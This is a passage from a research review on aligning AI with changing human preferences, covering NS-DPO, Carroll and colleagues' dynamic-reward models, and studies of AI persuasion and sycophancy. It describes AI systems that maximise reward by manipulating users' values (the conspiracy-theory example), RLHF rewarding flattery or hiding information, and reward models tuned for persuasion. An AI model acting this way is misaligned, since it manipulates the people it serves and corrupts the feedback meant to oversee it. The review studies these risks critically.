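where d is the number of features and B is the most that preferences can have drifted in total. With 8 features and 100 time steps, γ should be 0.95 if B is 2 and 0.9 if B is 8. But the proof takes B as known, and a developer would have to guess it.

NS-DPO worked well in experiments with large changes in preferences. One data set had 10,000 comparisons spread at random over 100 time steps, with one reward model supplying the early verdicts and another the later ones. When the two models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences. NS-DPO still predicted more than half of the new verdicts correctly, and its lead over the standard methods reached about 20 percentage points in some tests. In another data set, opinions on global issues moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians.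 NS-DPO was right more than 60% of the time and the standard methods about 55%. Adding the date to the prompt hardly helped. On data without any drift, NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO, so discounting older comparisons may do little harm when there is plenty of data.

However, the researchers created the drift in these experiments by switching or blending sources of preferences, not by observing people who changed their minds. For one group of tests, they calculated γ from the date of the switch, but developers seldom know when people's values changed, or whether they did. The researchers also scored every method against the newest preferences, which assumes that those are the right ones to follow.

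### When the system can change the person

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else. The question is harder when the system itself can influence the later preference. Carroll and colleagues study this situation with what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

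- the possible states of the world, s
- the person's possible cognitive states, θ
- the system's possible actions, a
- the probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that an action leads to a particular new state of the world and of the person
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state, which gives that version of the person's evaluation of each step

An ordinary decision process has only one reward function, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In a DR-MDP, different versions of the person may favour different policies. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every version of the person that could come about.

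In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives −100 points to each step that shows him conspiracy theories, even if he has already become a believer, while believing Bob gives each such step +100. Doing nothing is worth 0. Natural Bob therefore wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, and believing Bob wants it to always show them.

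If Bob starts in his natural state and the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step, the total score depends on whether it is calculated using his original values or the values he holds later.

| Number of steps | Bob as he is at each step | Bob as he was at the start | Bob as he is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
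| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

Carroll and colleagues define total real-time reward as the sum of the scores Bob gives each step as he experiences it. A system that maximises this sum over three or more steps will turn him into a believer, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial dislike, even though letting him score each step seems respectful. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do something similar, because they count each click at the moment the user makes it. They also prove more generally that if a permanent change can raise a person's average reward above the best average possible without it, making the change is optimal over a long enough period.

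Planning for shorter periods is only a partial solution. Clickbait, for example, increases engagement immediately but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Using the initial reward instead protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a believer, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because if he still believes the theories, he will ask for more of them.

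Most people would say that natural Bob should decide, but this doesn't follow from the numbers. The same numbers could describe a fitness coach persuading someone who hates running to take it up, and that person coming to love it. Many people would approve of the coach. Carroll and colleagues likewise conclude that the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right answer. Adding Bob's cognitive state to the description would not identify it either.

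### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could have when people's evaluations change. In another of their test cases, taken from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and rate each further step of that life at −10.

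| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Favours turning people into versions that are easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays off after a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in the starting values, or make Derek a poet and keep him miserable |
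| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their values, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave the natural course of their values unchanged | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
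| Privileged reward | One version that someone has judged to be correct | Someone has to make that judgement, and the system may still move the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction, because any version can veto a change |

ParetoUD first rules out any policy that some version of the person would rate below doing nothing. It then chooses a remaining policy that cannot be changed to benefit one version without making another worse off. This is the safest of the eight, but it gives a helpful answer only when the versions largely agree. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction.

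RLHF is closest to the final and myopic objectives. Raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them, so training can reward flattery or hiding inconvenient information. *Right Now, Wrong Then* compares NS-DPO to different objectives: privileged reward, because NS-DPO treats present preferences as the ones that matter, and initial reward, because future users will receive an assistant trained on preferences from their past.

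Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective will be satisfactory in every case. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends and pupils whose values are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Holding people back without trying to

An assistant can slow a change in values even if nobody has given it an objective that favours doing so. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models this with a population of users who each have a personal assistant. Leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration, and treating values as a position on a single scale, the model is

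M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t))

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t))

V is the user's values and M is the assistant's estimate of them. E is the position that best suits current conditions, which may change. λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, w is how quickly the user learns from experience, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its estimate.

If E moves at a steady speed v, these equations imply that the user ends up trailing it by v(1 + α/λ)/w. Suppose v is 1 unit a year and w is 0.2. Without an assistant, the user trails by 5 units. An assistant with α = 0.2 that updates slowly, with λ = 0.1, increases the gap to 15 units. The gap is 7 units with λ = 0.5 and 6 with λ = 1. Following the latest values closely therefore removes most of the gap the assistant adds, but not all of it, because the assistant always learns the user's values a little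 late.

In the model, people use the assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values. A user and an assistant that agree can therefore keep relying on each other while both fall further behind. The paper calls this a trust trap.

The model assumes that some values suit current conditions best and that people benefit from adopting them. This assumption is reasonable for many practical norms, but not for all moral ones. Someone who opposed slavery in a society that depended on it would have counted as poorly adapted. The paper accepts that people may sometimes have a moral duty to resist what their society is doing, and says it makes no claim about which values are right. The size of the effect also depends on α, which is assumed in the model but which experiments can help measure.

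### How much AI systems change people's judgements

The largest experiments measured deliberate persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of 19 language models and 707 political issues, with 76,977 British adults. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of an earlier version's effect remained.

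Larger models were more persuasive, but tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Supplying a lot of information worked better. Telling models to give facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling them to be persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. Using it to choose among at least 12 possible replies made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. A developer who wanted to influence users would therefore need only the ordinary tools of RLHF with a different target.

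Conversations can affect actions as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

Moral judgements also appear to change. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. People then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, arguing for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

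| Conversation | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate effects are large by the usual standard, with a Cohen's d (a change measured in standard deviations) of 1.58 for strictness and 0.83 for leniency. But they are hard to interpret because extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time even without an intervention, and the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because participants' ratings in them started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a study that chose the direction of the argument at random would be more convincing.

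They also conclude that people were unaware of the influence, because the participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. That is indirect evidence, since someone may notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader.

An AI system can influence people without anyone intending it to. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Afterwards, those who used the sycophantic model felt more in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The differences were larger in two further experiments with 1,605 people, which used imagined conflicts.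 Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not significantly reduce the effect.

Both groups received advice from an AI, so these results don't show how either compares with receiving no advice. People rated the sycophantic responses as better and trusted the model more. This matters for value learning because training on such ratings would strengthen the influence, and users' later judgements would then seem to confirm that the assistant had been right to agree with them.

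Suggestions can change people's views, as conversations can. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found in two experiments with 2,582 people that writing with an autocomplete program moved their views towards the position its suggestions favoured. According to Teng and colleagues, this happened even when people had been warned about the bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed.

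Using an AI can also change what people want from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a human and an AI for discussing an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Those who talked to the AI became more willing to choose an AI in future, even if they had originally asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Some of these changes may reflect new beliefs about AI rather than a change in what people value in a conversation, since those who expected little from an AI could have found it more supportive than they thought.

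### Which changes should a system accept?

A strong influence can still be welcome. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short dialogues with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20% for at least two months. This is the reverse of Bob's case, and few people would want to undo it. A system therefore needs a way to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

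In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. In another version, the assistant has learned in training that users are more satisfied if it soothes their worries about health than if it keeps encouraging good habits. It soothes Alice, who ends up eating badly and is content.

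Here is how several possible tests would judge soothing Alice and encouraging Derek to become a poet.

| Test | Soothing Alice | Encouraging Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person approve beforehand? | No | Yes |
| Does the person approve afterwards? | Yes | No |
| Would the person approve after informed reflection? | Probably not, if her health is still at risk | Unclear |
| Was the process honest, and did it leave the person in control? | No, if the assistant played down the risk | Yes, if the encouragement was honest |
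| Is there a good reason for the change? | Only if her worries were exaggerated | His ambition is a reason to try, and his experience is a reason to stop |

There is a good case for relying on Alice's prior approval, because she foresaw her later request and said what to do about it. But if her health recovered and her doctor said an occasional burger was harmless, her old instruction would bind her for a reason that no longer applied. For Derek, relying on prior approval means encouraging him for as long as he lives, however unhappy he becomes.

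Approval afterwards is even less reliable, because a system can produce it. Believing Bob approves of what happened to him, and Alice approves once the assistant has soothed her. Requiring approval both before and after would avoid these results, but it would rule out helping Derek, who approves only before.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Pettigrew proposes a compromise: a person weighs the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose Derek's present self gives a year as a poet +10 points and his future self gives it −10. If his present self has 60% of the weight and his future self has 40%, the total is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, and he should become a poet. If the weights are reversed, the total is −2 and he shouldn't. The proposal makes the disagreement explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights. It also needs a safeguard, because a system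 could change the total by making Derek's future self enthusiastic about an option.

Relying on informed reflection avoids treating a person's values at any one moment as decisive. It works fairly well for Alice, who would probably object if she learned that the assistant had calmed her by leaving out the risks. It may not settle Derek's case. He already knows that poetry might make him unhappy and wants it anyway, and if Paul is right about transformative experiences, he can't learn by reflection what that life would be like.

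### Judging how the change came about

Another approach looks at how someone's values changed rather than which version of the person approves. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems inevitably affect how people form their preferences, so developers should govern that influence. They want changes in values to be coherent, endorsed on reflection and grounded in good evidence. They also want the changes to leave people more capable of acting for themselves and to stay within limits that prevent manipulation.

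This approach treats the two versions of Alice's story differently, although both end with her wanting fast food. If she changed her mind on her own, or because her doctor gave her an accurate report, the assistant can reasonably follow her new wishes. But if the assistant caused the change by soothing her justified worries, her new wishes are poor evidence of what she values.

Kanwal and Tran also distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. On this view, Alice's values may not have changed. She can crave fast food and still have a lasting commitment to health, and she meant her first instruction for that situation. A single request is weak evidence that she has given up the commitment. If she makes the same request for months and explains it calmly, the case for following it is much stronger.

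The test of process is less decisive for Derek. An honest assistant could tell him that many people who achieve this kind of ambition dislike the life that follows, and he might still want help. Encouraging him would then be a legitimate influence, but it could turn out badly for him. Once he hates being a poet, he has a good reason to stop, because he has learned from experience what that life is like. The assistant should help him stop if he wants to, even though his earlier self would have told him to carry on.

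Asking people for their reasons is a practical way to examine the process. Alice might say that her doctor has cleared her, which the assistant can check, or only that she no longer worries about it. But a stated reason is not enough, because people can invent reasons afterward and an AI can supply them. Someone who changed their mind in one of Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-filled conversations could have given several reasons, some false. A developer would have to ask whether the reasons are true and whether the person would keep the new view after learning that one of them was false.

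None of these tests works for every case, but developers do not need a complete theory to be more suspicious of some changes than others. It is most useful to know whether the assistant caused the change. Experiments can answer this for groups of users. Shi and colleagues, for example, assigned conversation partners at random. Developers could give two randomly chosen groups different versions of an assistant and ask both to judge the same anchor items several months later. If both groups have changed in the same way, the difference between the versions is not the cause. If only one group has changed, developers should examine what its version told people before training on the new verdicts. To detect an influence that both versions share, they would also need a group that does not use the assistant or similar ones, which will be hard to find once nearly everyone uses them.
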